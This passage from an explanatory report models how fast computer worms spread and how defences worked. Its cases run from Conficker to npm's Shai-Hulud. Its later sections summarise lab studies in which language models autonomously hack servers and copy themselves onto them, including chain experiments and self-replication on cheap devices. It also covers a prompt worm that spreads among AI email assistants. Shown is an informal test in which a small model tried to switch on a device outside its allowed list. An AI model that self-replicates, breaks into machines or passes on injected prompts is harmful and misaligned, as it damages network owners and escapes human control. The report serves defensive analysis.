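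Countries with national centres did no better than those without. If the centres had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the observed one about 54 percent of the time. Countries with centres also did not show clearly slower growth or lower peaks.

Only a handful of countries had such centres, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit. German staff said that much of their country's response to Conficker came before their centre opened. Internet providers may also have ignored a botnet that no one controlled any longer. Asghari and colleagues reply that this would still be a failure of the centres, which were meant to get providers to act. They also warn that a machine with Conficker is open to other malware. About 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records, although changing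 and shared addresses may have inflated this figure.

Conditions before the outbreak mattered much more. Peak infection varied between countries, from 0.01 percent to over 1 percent of broadband subscribers. After allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, the level of technological development and the share of unlicensed software explained 78 percent of the remaining variation. At the same level of development, countries with high piracy rates had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low rates. Users of unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing access to Windows. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend giving security updates to everyone by default, including people who haven't paid for the software.

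Conficker infections declined so slowly that in many countries people replaced or upgraded Windows XP and Vista computers faster than the worm disappeared. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after it came out.

### Shai-Hulud in software packages

Shai-Hulud spreads through software packages, not from one internet address to another. Developers build programs out of packages downloaded from public registries. The largest registry for JavaScript is npm, which GitHub owns. When someone installs an infected package, the malware searches the machine for credentials, such as the tokens that let a program log in to an online service. If it finds an npm token, it logs in as that developer and publishes infected versions of the developer's own packages.

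Shai-Hulud is not a worm in the strictest sense, because an infection starts when somebody installs a package. But many companies build and test their software with automated systems that install packages without human involvement.

The security firm Socket disclosed the first wave on 15 September 2025, according to CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, puts the number of affected packages at more than 500 by 23 September.

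GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) describes how the company responded to the first wave by removing more than 500 infected packages from the registry and blocking new uploads that contained known traces of the malware. Every new infected package has to pass through the registry, so GitHub could act against the whole outbreak, which no single internet provider could have done against Code Red or Slammer. GitHub says that its action and that of the packages' maintainers prevented an endless stream of attacks. This is plausible, but the company is judging its own work.

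CISA's alert does not give the hours between a package's infection and its removal, so it is impossible to say how much of the spread the takedown prevented. The dates do allow a rough estimate of speed. Going from one package to 500 takes nine doublings. If the worm began shortly before its disclosure, those doublings took eight or nine days at most, so the number of infected packages doubled about once a day or faster. The number of infected machines may have grown at a different rate, because one stolen token can give access to dozens of packages at once. Still, an outbreak at roughly this pace would leave people days to respond, compared with seconds for Slammer.

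Removing packages doesn't undo the theft of credentials. Shai-Hulud sent the stolen credentials to its operators and also posted them publicly. They included npm tokens and keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. CISA therefore told organisations to replace all developer credentials immediately, and to use only package versions from before 16 September. Revoking a stolen token protects the packages it gives access to, much as a patch protects a machine, but it has to happen before the thief uses the token.

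The takedown ended the first wave but did not prevent another. On 25 November, Hicks (2025) reported in *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* that a second wave was spreading through popular packages and again leaking credentials. BeyondMachines' *massive npm supply chain attack dubbed shai hulud 2 actively exploiting packages* names packages from companies such as Zapier, PostHog and Postman, and mentions hundreds of supporting libraries. It is unclear whether tokens stolen in September helped start the second wave. A filter for traces of the old malware could easily miss a new version.

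In December GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) announced plans to make the method itself less useful, and similar attacks continued into 2026. In *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026), GitHub describes a pattern over the past year of malware spreading quickly to hundreds of projects, and lists the changes it had made by July:

- Since March, anyone who finds leaked GitHub tokens can have more types of them revoked through an automated service. Since June, companies have been able to revoke all of a user's credentials at once.
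- Since May, maintainers have been able to require a person's approval, with a second login factor, before a new version of a package goes public. A token stolen from an automated system is then not enough to publish anything.
- Version 12 of the npm program, announced in June, no longer runs a package's installation scripts unless the user has approved them. The worm relied on these scripts to start as soon as someone installed a package.
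- Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping packages up to date, has waited until a new version is three days old before proposing it. Security fixes are exempt.

The three-day wait affects growth much as patching does. If the registry removes every infected version within three days, developers who wait never install one, and an outbreak dies out if enough of them wait. But the wait applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, and somebody still has to detect the malware within those three days. If most users wait, automated scanners and security firms have to do most of the detection.

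The approval step is optional, and many users will allow some installation scripts because some popular packages need them. GitHub gives no infection counts from before and after the changes, so their effect on the 2026 attacks is unknown.

### Timing and effect compared

| Defence | Outbreak | When it took effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching between outbreaks | Code Red, August 2001 | Partly before the worm returned | Contributed to slower growth and a quarter fewer infections |
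| Port blocking | Slammer, January 2003 | From within an hour, after saturation | Less congestion, no fewer infections |
| Counter-worm (Welchia) | Blaster, August 2003 | A week after the outbreak began | Removed some copies of Blaster, congested networks |
| Firewall on by default | Windows worms after August 2004 | Before the outbreaks | Probably large for home computers, small inside offices |
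| Kill switch | WannaCry, May 2017 | After seven hours, before saturation | Stopped the worm on newly exploited machines that could reach the domain |
| Blocking control domains | Conficker, from early 2009 | More than two months after the outbreak began | Kept most machines from the authors, did not stop the spread |
| National clean-up centres | Conficker, mostly after 2010 | Around or after the peak | No measurable effect |
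| Registry takedown and upload filter | Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Within days, after hundreds of packages | Ended the first wave but did not prevent the second |
| Revoking credentials | Shai-Hulud, from September 2025 | After the theft | Makes stolen tokens useless, total effect unmeasured |
| Publishing approval, script limits and waiting period | Package worms, from May 2026 | Before later attacks | Unmeasured |

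Of these defences, only patching depends on knowing the flaw, because someone has to find the flaw and the vendor has to write a fix before owners can install it. Welchia also depended on patching, since it delivered Microsoft's fix. Neino told Congress that the response to WannaCry could have broken down completely if the flaw had been a zero-day and there had been no kill switch.

Port blocking, the kill switch, domain blocking and the upload filter can be used only after defenders have seen the worm's traffic or taken apart its code, so some machines will already be infected. These defences can work against a worm that uses a zero-day, but only if it spreads slowly enough or, as with WannaCry, if its code happens to contain a weakness that someone finds within hours.

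A default firewall, limits on new connections, approval before publishing and a ban on automatic installation scripts all work without knowledge of the flaw or the worm. They are the only defences here that can protect a machine from the first copy of a worm that uses an unknown flaw. They should also be the most effective against an AI-driven worm that tries many different flaws, because they close off a route whichever flaw the worm uses. Their weakness is the exceptions people make to get their work done, such as the open file-sharing ports through which Conficker and WannaCry spread inside organisations.

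## The measured speed of AI-driven worms

The best evidence of how fast an AI-driven worm would double comes from laboratory tests that three groups published in 2026. Past outbreaks can't show this, because none of those worms had to work out how to attack each machine. The groups' figures range from under an hour per copy to a doubling time of several days, largely because each group tested a different part of the spreading process.

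### Half of a small network in five days

Guan and colleagues ran their worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time, without human help. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. A typical run produced about five generations of copies, and no run produced more than seven.

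The paper states that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network on average, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of vulnerabilities identified. Dividing 23.1 by the network's 33 machines gives 70.0 percent. The paper's other headline figure, that the worm copied itself to 61.8 percent of the network, is a share of all 33 machines.

The worm found the right weakness in 82 percent of attempts but gained control in only 44 percent, mostly because of errors in the code it wrote. Once it controlled a machine, it copied itself there 88 percent of the time. The 44 percent figure gives extra weight to difficult machines, which took many attempts, while easy ones were captured early and dropped out of the count. When averaged by machine, the success rate was a little over half. Although most attempts failed, the worm could still capture most of the network because different copies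 kept trying the same targets.

The worm took about five days to spread from one machine to half of the 33-machine network. That is about four doublings, or one every 30 hours on average. Slammer doubled about every 6 seconds, some 18,000 times as fast, and Code Red doubled about every 25 minutes. Guan and colleagues attribute the AI-driven worm's slow pace to the hundreds of model queries that each target required.

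A real network would probably have slowed the worm further, since every test machine had a weakness and none had active defences. The test network was also flat, so every machine could contact every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. They acknowledge that the worm's measured times may also be optimistic because it could use a shared pool of processors from the start, whereas a real worm would have to capture its own.

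The choice of model had the opposite effect. Guan and colleagues used a fairly small model from 2025 and did not train it further for the task. A better model would presumably make fewer coding errors.

### Why 33 machines can't give a growth rate

The 30-hour doubling time is only an average over the first five days. It is not a growth rate in the sense used for Code Red and Slammer, which assumes exponential growth, because Guan and colleagues report that the number of infected machines grew linearly at first and then more slowly.

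The difference is large even on so small a network. A logistic curve that starts from one machine and reaches half of 33 after five days has a $K$ of

$$\frac{\ln 32}{5} \approx 0.69 \text{ per day},$$

which is a doubling time of one day. On that curve the worm would have about 2 machines after one day, 4 after two days and 26 after seven. A straight line to the same halfway point gives about 4 machines after one day and 7 after two. The actual average after seven days was 20.4, well short of the logistic curve's 26.

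Because growth was linear, ten infected machines captured others no faster than two did. Guan and colleagues don't explain this, but there are several likely reasons. If the shared processors were the bottleneck, extra copies would only have waited longer for answers. Copies may have duplicated one another's work, since there were so few targets. The worm probably captured the easiest machines first, leaving harder ones as the number of copies grew. Averaging could also have straightened the curve, because 15 runs that each speed up at a different time average out to a steadier rise than any single run shows.

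Only some of these reasons would hold outside the laboratory. The first version of Code Red also grew linearly, but a corrected version grew exponentially about a week later. So linear growth in one experiment doesn't rule out exponential growth for this kind of worm.

The experiment's five days of data are not enough to forecast how fast the worm would spread through a larger population. Suppose 100,000 machines are vulnerable. If the worm kept capturing 3.3 machines a day, its average until it held half the experimental network, it would take 41 years to infect 50,000 machines. If it instead doubled every 30 hours, a rate also based on those five days, it would take three weeks.

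Hardware is one reason to doubt the three weeks. To keep growing exponentially, the worm needs each generation to add machines that can run its model. With 5 suitable machines out of 33 and a 69 percent success rate at setting up the model, about one capture in ten would have added processing power. If processing power sets the pace, and each machine running the model captures others fast enough for a 30-hour doubling time, the real doubling time is

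$$\frac{30 \text{ hours}}{(5/33)\times 0.69} \approx 290 \text{ hours},$$

or 12 days. This is only an illustration, because the share of suitable machines varies widely between a research cluster and an ordinary office.

Finding targets would also take longer. Slammer could guess addresses at random because a single copy needed only about 14 seconds on average to find a vulnerable machine. A worm that spends hours on each target loses far more time when it picks a machine it can't exploit. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and the worm couldn't tell in advance which, its growth could be up to ten times slower than on a network where every machine had a weakness.

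### A chain of four servers

The shortest times come from Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes over 1,000 experiments in which a model had to break into a server, copy an AI model onto it and get the copy to answer questions. The open-weight models, all from the Qwen family, copied themselves. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models run only on their companies' own systems, so they copied a Qwen model instead of themselves.

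The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. The number before the B in a Qwen model's name is how many billions of parameters, or adjustable numbers, the model has.

| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
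| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | – | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | – | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Some models refused often. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. Counting those runs as failures would lower their success rates to 15 and 7 percent. Excluding refusals makes sense when judging what a worm could do, since its author would pick a model that doesn't refuse.

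Air and colleagues emphasise that the small Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4. But the models had only 48 and 36 runs, so either one's true success rate could plausibly be between about 20 and nearly 50 percent. The improvement between generations of Claude is much too large to be chance. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considers this improvement the new part of the result. The article also reports that experts think it is too soon to panic.

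In this test, breaking in was easier than copying. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Guan and colleagues' worm struggled to break in but usually succeeded in copying itself, a step the researchers had prepared help for. Neither result shows which step would limit a worm in real networks, because each depends on how hard the researchers made the targets and how much help they gave.

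Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could attack the next machine. In the most realistic test, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented server in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each server had a different flaw, and no person intervened. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes each.

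If every copy had continued attacking and always succeeded at that pace, the number of infected machines would have doubled about every 54 minutes. But the chain's timing describes three successes in a row. At the 33 percent success rate that Qwen3.6-27B achieved in the main test, three first attempts in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries. Suppose that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, and that each copy always has a new target. The number of copies then grows by a third every 54 minutes and doubles in

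$$54 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(4/3)} \approx 130 \text{ minutes}.$$

Each copy would also need to survive for about three attempts, or nearly three hours, just to replace itself on average.

In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell with each successive copy, from 19 percent at the first step to 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. The copies still broke in almost every time, and most failures came afterwards, while they were transferring the model and starting it. The targets also differed from step to step, so these figures don't show that copies lose ability as they multiply.

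Two hours is well below Guan and colleagues' 30, mainly because the task was much narrower. Each server had one easily exploited flaw, no defences, and login details stored where real web applications rarely keep them. The worm had its target's name in advance, and every server had a graphics processor able to run the model. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers that are also reachable and exploitable would probably be the main bottleneck in the real world, but they did not test that step. Their chain is therefore better evidence of how long copying takes once a suitable target has been found than of how fast an outbreak would grow.

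### Cheap devices and the objections to Anthropic's study

Few machines can run a worm that needs data-centre hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study that the AI company Anthropic published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) ask whether small models could spread across household devices instead. They estimate that such a worm would have a doubling time of days. They also expect it to be difficult to stop, since switching off one machine would leave the other copies running.

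The study has three main parts. In the first, a 9-billion-parameter model got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In the second, a 26-billion-parameter model ran split across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The third tested copying on eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the whole cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is much larger than the models that would have to run on such devices.

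Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that their success at the set-up task rose from 45 percent in the first generation of copies to as high as 84 percent in later ones. An ordinary worm's code stays the same, so its $K$ usually falls as targets run out. If copies of an AI-driven worm became better with experience, $K$ could rise for a while, and an early measurement would understate the later pace.

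The TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. If each target takes 200 queries of 500 tokens, a modest reading of the "hundreds" that Guan and colleagues report, the boxes would need three days per target. Capturing the 15 more boxes needed to run a second model would take 45 days at that rate. A doubling time of days is therefore plausible only for a model that is faster or small enough to fit on one or a few devices.

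Smaller models are faster but less reliable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) informally tested a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory. It wrote about 13 tokens per second, a rate at which the same 100,000 tokens would take just over two hours. It also tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of three devices. The 4-billion-parameter version needed more memory than the board could spare. Six prompts on one board are thin evidence, but they illustrate how much small models would have to improve.

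Zhou and Freeman expect that gap to close quickly. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and worms that carry a small model "may be possible soon after". They call this a rough estimate, according to the Dispute Index. The estimate is also based on ability in a simplified test, so a small model could match GLM-5.2 on schedule and still be unable to spread across real devices.

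The simplifications were substantial. The emulated devices had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound on real-world success. The devices were too small to run the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had removed some security steps. Saxton quotes the study: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

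Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and heads the software company CIQ, considers the study misleading. In posts quoted by Nolan, he objects that Anthropic's testing software launched the AI programs, that their instructions told them to spread, and that they needed no password to get into the target machines. He concludes that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate its headline claim. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw the study more favourably, as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

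Kurtzer's point about passwords is strong, because a worm that never has to break in skips the step where Guan and colleagues' worm failed most often. The separate server matters at least as much, because shutting it down can stop a worm that depends on it. The study does not show a worm surviving on the devices it captures.

The programs had instructions to spread, which counts against the idea that an AI system might start copying itself on its own initiative. This matters less for estimating how fast a worm could spread, because a criminal who released one would give it the same instructions, and its speed would not depend on whose idea it was.

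These objections do not apply equally to the other two studies. The worms tested by Guan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues had to exploit real kinds of weakness to get in, and Air and colleagues' copies ran on the servers they had captured. No test combines break-ins on a network with ordinary defences, models running only on captured machines, and enough machines for the number of copies to double several times.

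| Study | Tested on | Pace | Main simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | 33 machines of many types | Half the network in about 5 days, or 30 hours per doubling | Every machine vulnerable, flat network, no defences, shared processors |
| Air and colleagues | Chain of four servers | 54 minutes per successful step | One easy flaw per server, target named in advance, suitable processors everywhere |
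| Zhou and Freeman | Eight emulated Android devices | Doubling time of days (an estimate) | No login needed, directing model on a separate server |

### Prompt worms spread at the pace of messages

None of these times apply to a prompt worm, which doesn't have to break into a machine or carry a model with it. Guan and colleagues cite a demonstration by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025) in which a self-copying prompt spread among AI email assistants. An assistant retrieved the prompt from stored messages while preparing a reply, then passed it on. Guan and colleagues describe the model in such systems as the target or medium of the attack, not the engine that carries it out.

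The growth rate of a prompt worm is easy to write down. If an infected agent sends $m$ messages a day to others, and a share $q$ of them infect a new agent, then early in the outbreak

$$K = mq.$$

With 20 messages a day and a $q$ of 5 percent, $K$ is 1 per day and the number of infected agents doubles every 17 hours. With automated agents that exchange 2,000 messages a day, the number would double every 10 minutes at the same $q$. These figures are invented and assume that each agent handles a message as soon as it arrives, but they show why one laboratory result can't supply a general speed. An experiment can measure how often a given model obeys the hidden text, which is part of $q$, but the number of messages depends on how people use their agents.

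$q$ can also change overnight. Many agents rely on the same few models and messaging services, so a company that filters the text or updates its model could protect all its users at once, much as GitHub could block infected packages for everyone who used npm. This would not help agents that run an open-weight model on their owner's computer and get their messages outside those services.

### More time to respond, but no single patch

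With a doubling time of 30 hours, defenders would have far more time than they had against Slammer or Code Red. By the threshold worked out earlier, they could stop the outbreak by removing each infected machine within 43 hours on average. If they could instead block the worm everywhere at once, they would have about 12 days to do so before it infected 1 percent of 100,000 vulnerable machines. People who respond within 24 hours could meet either deadline.

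But the clock starts when a machine is infected, not when somebody notices. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of 10 days for intrusions at companies, from a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. If infected machines stayed active for 10 days on average, the reproduction number would be

$$R = \frac{10 \times 24}{43} \approx 5.5,$$

and the worm would still infect nearly every machine it could reach. The comparison is rough, because Mandiant's figure covers intrusions of all kinds. An AI-driven worm may well be more conspicuous than most: Air and colleagues mention large file transfers, network scanning and unusual use of graphics processors as possible signs. Their larger Qwen model alone takes up about 119 GB. Still, the extra time is of use only to organisations that are watching for such signs.

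Slow growth also gives people time to write and install patches, but patches help less against a worm that can choose among many weaknesses. WannaCry relied on one flaw, so installing one patch on every machine would have reduced its $K$ to zero. If a worm could use 20 equally common flaws and each machine had just one of them, patching one flaw everywhere would lower $K$ by 5 percent and lengthen a doubling time of 30 hours to less than 32. Owners would have to patch ten of the flaws everywhere to lengthen it to 60 hours. On real networks many machines have several weaknesses, which makes each patch even less useful.

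Cleaning has the same problem. The threshold of 43 hours assumes that a machine can't catch the worm again once someone has dealt with it. That is reasonable when the owner has closed the only way in, but an AI-driven worm might come back through another weakness. The outbreak would then behave more like Mirai, whose victims could be reinfected after a restart. With a doubling time of 30 hours, $K$ is 0.55 per day. If owners cleaned each machine after 10 days on average, at a rate $c$ of 0.1 per day, without making it any safer, the infected share would level off at

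$$1 - \frac{c}{K} = 1 - \frac{0.1}{0.55} \approx 82 \text{ percent}.$$

Cleaning machines within 43 hours would still end the outbreak, because the average infected machine would be clean before it infected another. But owners would have to keep up that pace until the last copy was gone, since a single remaining copy could restart the outbreak.

A worm like Guan and colleagues' would spread slowly enough for people to patch machines in time, which they usually couldn't do against Code Red. But because the worm adapts, a patch might close only one of its many ways in. Limiting which machines can contact each other avoids this problem, and Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments and checking every request for access. If they had divided their test network into separate segments of four machines, each copy of the worm could have contacted only three other machines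 directly, instead of all 32.

### What faster models would change

Guan and colleagues expect this extra time to shrink as hardware and models become more efficient, because running the model accounts for most of the time their worm spends on a target.

By the earlier thresholds, cleaning machines one at a time stops working at a doubling time of about 17 hours if people need 24 hours to respond. A worm 1.8 times as fast as Guan and colleagues' would reach that threshold. Blocking the worm everywhere at once works until the doubling time falls to about 2.4 hours, which would take a worm 12 to 13 times as fast as theirs. A 1.8-fold speed-up is small by the standards of computing, so a defence plan that relies on people cleaning machines by hand has little margin even if the 30-hour doubling time is accurate.

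Fewer mistakes would speed up the worm's spread less than faster answers would. If all of its attempts had succeeded, instead of 44 percent, Guan and colleagues' worm could have captured the same machines perhaps two or three times as fast. That would be enough to cross the 17-hour threshold, but not the 2.4-hour one. A more capable model would also get into some machines the worm never captured, increasing both the vulnerable population and the growth rate.

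Other parts of the job don't get faster when the model does. A worm that carries its own model has to copy that model to each machine that will run it. Sending a 119 GB model takes at least 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. Air and colleagues report 30 to 60 minutes for each complete copy, on rented servers with good connections and easily exploited flaws.

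Faster models would thus bring Guan and colleagues' 30 hours closer to that hour, which is in the range of Code Red and Mirai. They would not bring it near Slammer's 6 seconds, because an AI-driven worm, unlike Slammer, has to read each machine's responses before choosing what to try next.

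## The supply of exploits and the race to patch

A worm needs a way into other machines, whether it doubles in seconds or in days. The attacker can prepare an exploit before releasing the worm, or have an AI model find a way into each machine as the worm spreads. The harder this is, the fewer people could launch a worm. If it takes a long time after a flaw becomes public, more machines will have been patched by the time the worm arrives.

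### Elite exploits as the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti argue that most attackers lack the elite exploit they would need for a damaging worm. Such an exploit gives an administrator's privileges on more than 10 million systems without any action by their users. Their main evidence is the Shadow Brokers leak of April 2017, which they treat as a natural experiment because the supply of exploits changed overnight while attackers' other skills stayed the same. WannaCry followed four weeks later. Halstead and Righetti say that both major worms of that year came within two months of the leak, but NotPetya struck on 27 June, a little over ten weeks after it.

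The weeks before the leak also support their argument. Attackers could already locate the flaw from Microsoft's patch of 14 March, but no major worm used it until working exploit code was public.

Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Both groups broadly agreed that developing an elite exploit is much harder than the other tasks in making a data-damaging worm, in many cases at least ten times harder. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round. They had first read an earlier version of the study, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

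A problem with the natural experiment is that anyone, including hobbyists and ordinary criminals, could download the leaked exploits for free, yet the two major worms that followed came from North Korea and Russia. If less skilled attackers had lacked only the exploit, some of them should have launched major worms that spring too. They may have launched smaller ones, which would be missing from a dataset that starts at a claimed $800 million in costs. These attackers also had fewer targets as owners installed the patch. Still, the episode suggests that an attacker also needs other skills, or a willingness to do indiscriminate damage, which Halstead and Righetti's formula counts separately.

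Some large outbreaks did not use an elite exploit. Mirai took over some 600,000 devices, mostly by trying common passwords. Witty's target had only about 12,000 vulnerable installations, far fewer than 10 million. The bottleneck argument is more convincing for the worms Halstead and Righetti had in mind, which have to get into large numbers of ordinary office computers and take enough control to do lasting damage.

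The survey also set a threshold for when AI would have eased the bottleneck: a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone with a frontier model, could develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. At the time of the survey, models were good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits for them, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos changed that in 2026. Halstead and Righetti did not consider the threshold met, because when they wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet it.

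### Ordinary weaknesses as a way around it

The worm that Guan and colleagues built got into most of their test network without an elite exploit. It used weaknesses that are common in companies and a model that runs on a single graphics processor.

Guan and colleagues say this matters because it could make tailored attacks much cheaper. A team of experts can tailor an attack to one organisation, but this is expensive, so they save it for valuable targets. An ordinary worm costs its author almost nothing per extra victim, but it works only on machines with flaws the author chose in advance. An AI-driven worm could tailor its attack to each victim at almost no extra cost to its author, because the model would run on captured machines.

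Earlier evaluations had dismissed models this small as too weak to be dangerous. Guan and colleagues suspect that such models reason well enough but have too little technical knowledge, and that the software around the model can supply much of what is missing. If they are right, the scarce skill is now building that software rather than writing exploits. They built theirs in a university research project and have withheld its details from the public.

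That barrier may not last. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that freely downloadable attack software now reproduces much of what a suspected state group had used in 2025, and that users range from states to lone individuals. Anthropic also judges the risk from AI to be greater across a whole attack than in exploit writing, which is closer to Guan and colleagues' view than to Halstead and Righetti's. In one case, criminals used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

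These cases are only indirect evidence about worms. People chose the targets and the aim was usually theft or spying, so the attackers didn't need an exploit that works on millions of machines. Anthropic also selected the most notable cases, and none of the cyber operations used its Mythos-class models, which are the best at writing exploits.

The two positions are mostly about different worms. With an elite exploit, a worm could cross from one organisation to the next unaided and spread as fast as WannaCry or faster. In recent years states have been behind such worms, but AI that could write elite exploits would let criminals and lone hackers launch them too. A worm that relies on ordinary weaknesses would take less skill at writing exploits, and patching a single flaw would not stop it. But firewalls hide most of those weaknesses from the internet, so the worm would probably spread slowly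 and do most of its harm inside networks it had already entered.

The key question is how common ordinary weaknesses are on machines that anyone on the internet can contact. In 2016 they were common enough on cameras and routers for Mirai to spread around the world, but nobody has shown that they are common enough on office computers for a worm to do the same.

### How long past worms left for patching

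A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Computer owners therefore have only the time between the patch's release and the worm's arrival to protect themselves.

Two earlier figures give a rough idea of how quickly they do so. At the pace measured after Code Red, the unpatched share halves about every three weeks. Qualys's figure for Conficker, 30 percent unpatched after roughly twelve weeks, means halving about every seven weeks. If the unpatched share halves every $h$ days, then $t$ days after the patch it is

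$$u = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The table applies both paces to seven worms.

| Outbreak | Days from patch to worm | Unpatched, halving every 3 weeks | Unpatched, halving every 7 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witty, March 2004 | 1 | 97% | 99% |
| Sasser, April 2004 | 17 | 57% | 79% |
| Code Red, July 2001 | 23 | 47% | 72% |
| Blaster, August 2003 | 26 | 42% | 69% |
| Conficker, November 2008 | 29 | 38% | 66% |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | 59 | 14% | 43% |
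| Slammer, January 2003 | About 180 | Under 1% | 8% |

For two of these worms, the date the flaw or exploit became public also matters. eEye published the flaw Code Red used eight days before the patch and 31 days before the outbreak. WannaCry's exploit had been public for 28 days when that outbreak began.

The percentages are estimates and probably too low. Both patching rates come from times when a worm was in the news, which presumably made people patch sooner than usual. Steady halving is also unrealistic over long periods, because some owners never patch. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines six months after the patch came out.

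Even at these paces, patching was too slow to prevent most of the outbreaks. By the earlier threshold, stopping a worm with a reproduction number of 5 requires patching about 80 percent of vulnerable machines, which takes about seven weeks at the faster pace and sixteen at the slower. Only WannaCry and Slammer left anywhere near that much time to patch, and both spread so quickly that stopping them would have required patching well over 80 percent.

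The median gap between patch and worm in the table is Blaster's 26 days. A worm that struck on the day of the patch would find 1.4 to 2.4 times as many unpatched machines as one that struck 26 days later. If it guessed addresses at random, its growth rate would be higher by the same factor. That difference is modest compared with the more than 700-fold variation in past doubling times.

A worm that arrived before the patch would change the response much more. In all seven outbreaks, a patch already existed, and owners could install it as soon as they heard about the worm. Without a patch, they could only filter traffic, disconnect machines or wait, and a cleaned machine could be infected again.

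### How AI shortens the interval

The time from a patch to the first attack can now be under two hours. On 17 July 2026 WordPress, software that runs a large share of the world's websites, received a patch for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard site without a password. Attackers were trying to exploit the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), a report from UT Austin's security centre, RSOC.

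The 90 minutes and Blaster's 26 days are not directly comparable, because the first figure ends at an attempt to use a flaw and the second at the release of a worm. Attackers may well have tried some of the older flaws before anybody released a worm for them. Fast cases also attract attention, so one of them is a poor guide to the average. Speed alone doesn't show that AI did the work, but Anthropic reports that opportunistic criminals race to exploit newly patched flaws, and that some used Claude to scan for and break into vulnerable systems more quickly.

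More direct evidence comes from Guan and colleagues, who tested their worm against three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 percent, compared with 44 percent for all its attempts. Three flaws are a small sample, and two of them help only an attacker who is already inside. But a model can evidently exploit a flaw it did not learn about in training.

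Guan and colleagues infer that a worm acting within days of a disclosure could outpace many organisations, perhaps most. This is consistent with the patching estimates, which imply that 91 to 96 percent of vulnerable machines would still lack a patch three days after its release.

More capable models may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The big improvement that Halstead and Righetti report for 2026 was in writing exploits, which is the skill that matters once a patch has revealed the flaw. A model could therefore shorten this time even if it were no better than its predecessors at finding flaws.

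Software makers can move quickly as well. In April 2026, cPanel, whose software manages web hosting, released fixed versions about 28 hours after confirming a flaw. Its comprehensive email to all partners and direct customers followed 23 hours later. A day's delay in telling people would hardly have mattered for a worm like Blaster, but if attackers need only 90 minutes, anyone who waits for the email is exposed for most of a day.

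### What defenders gain

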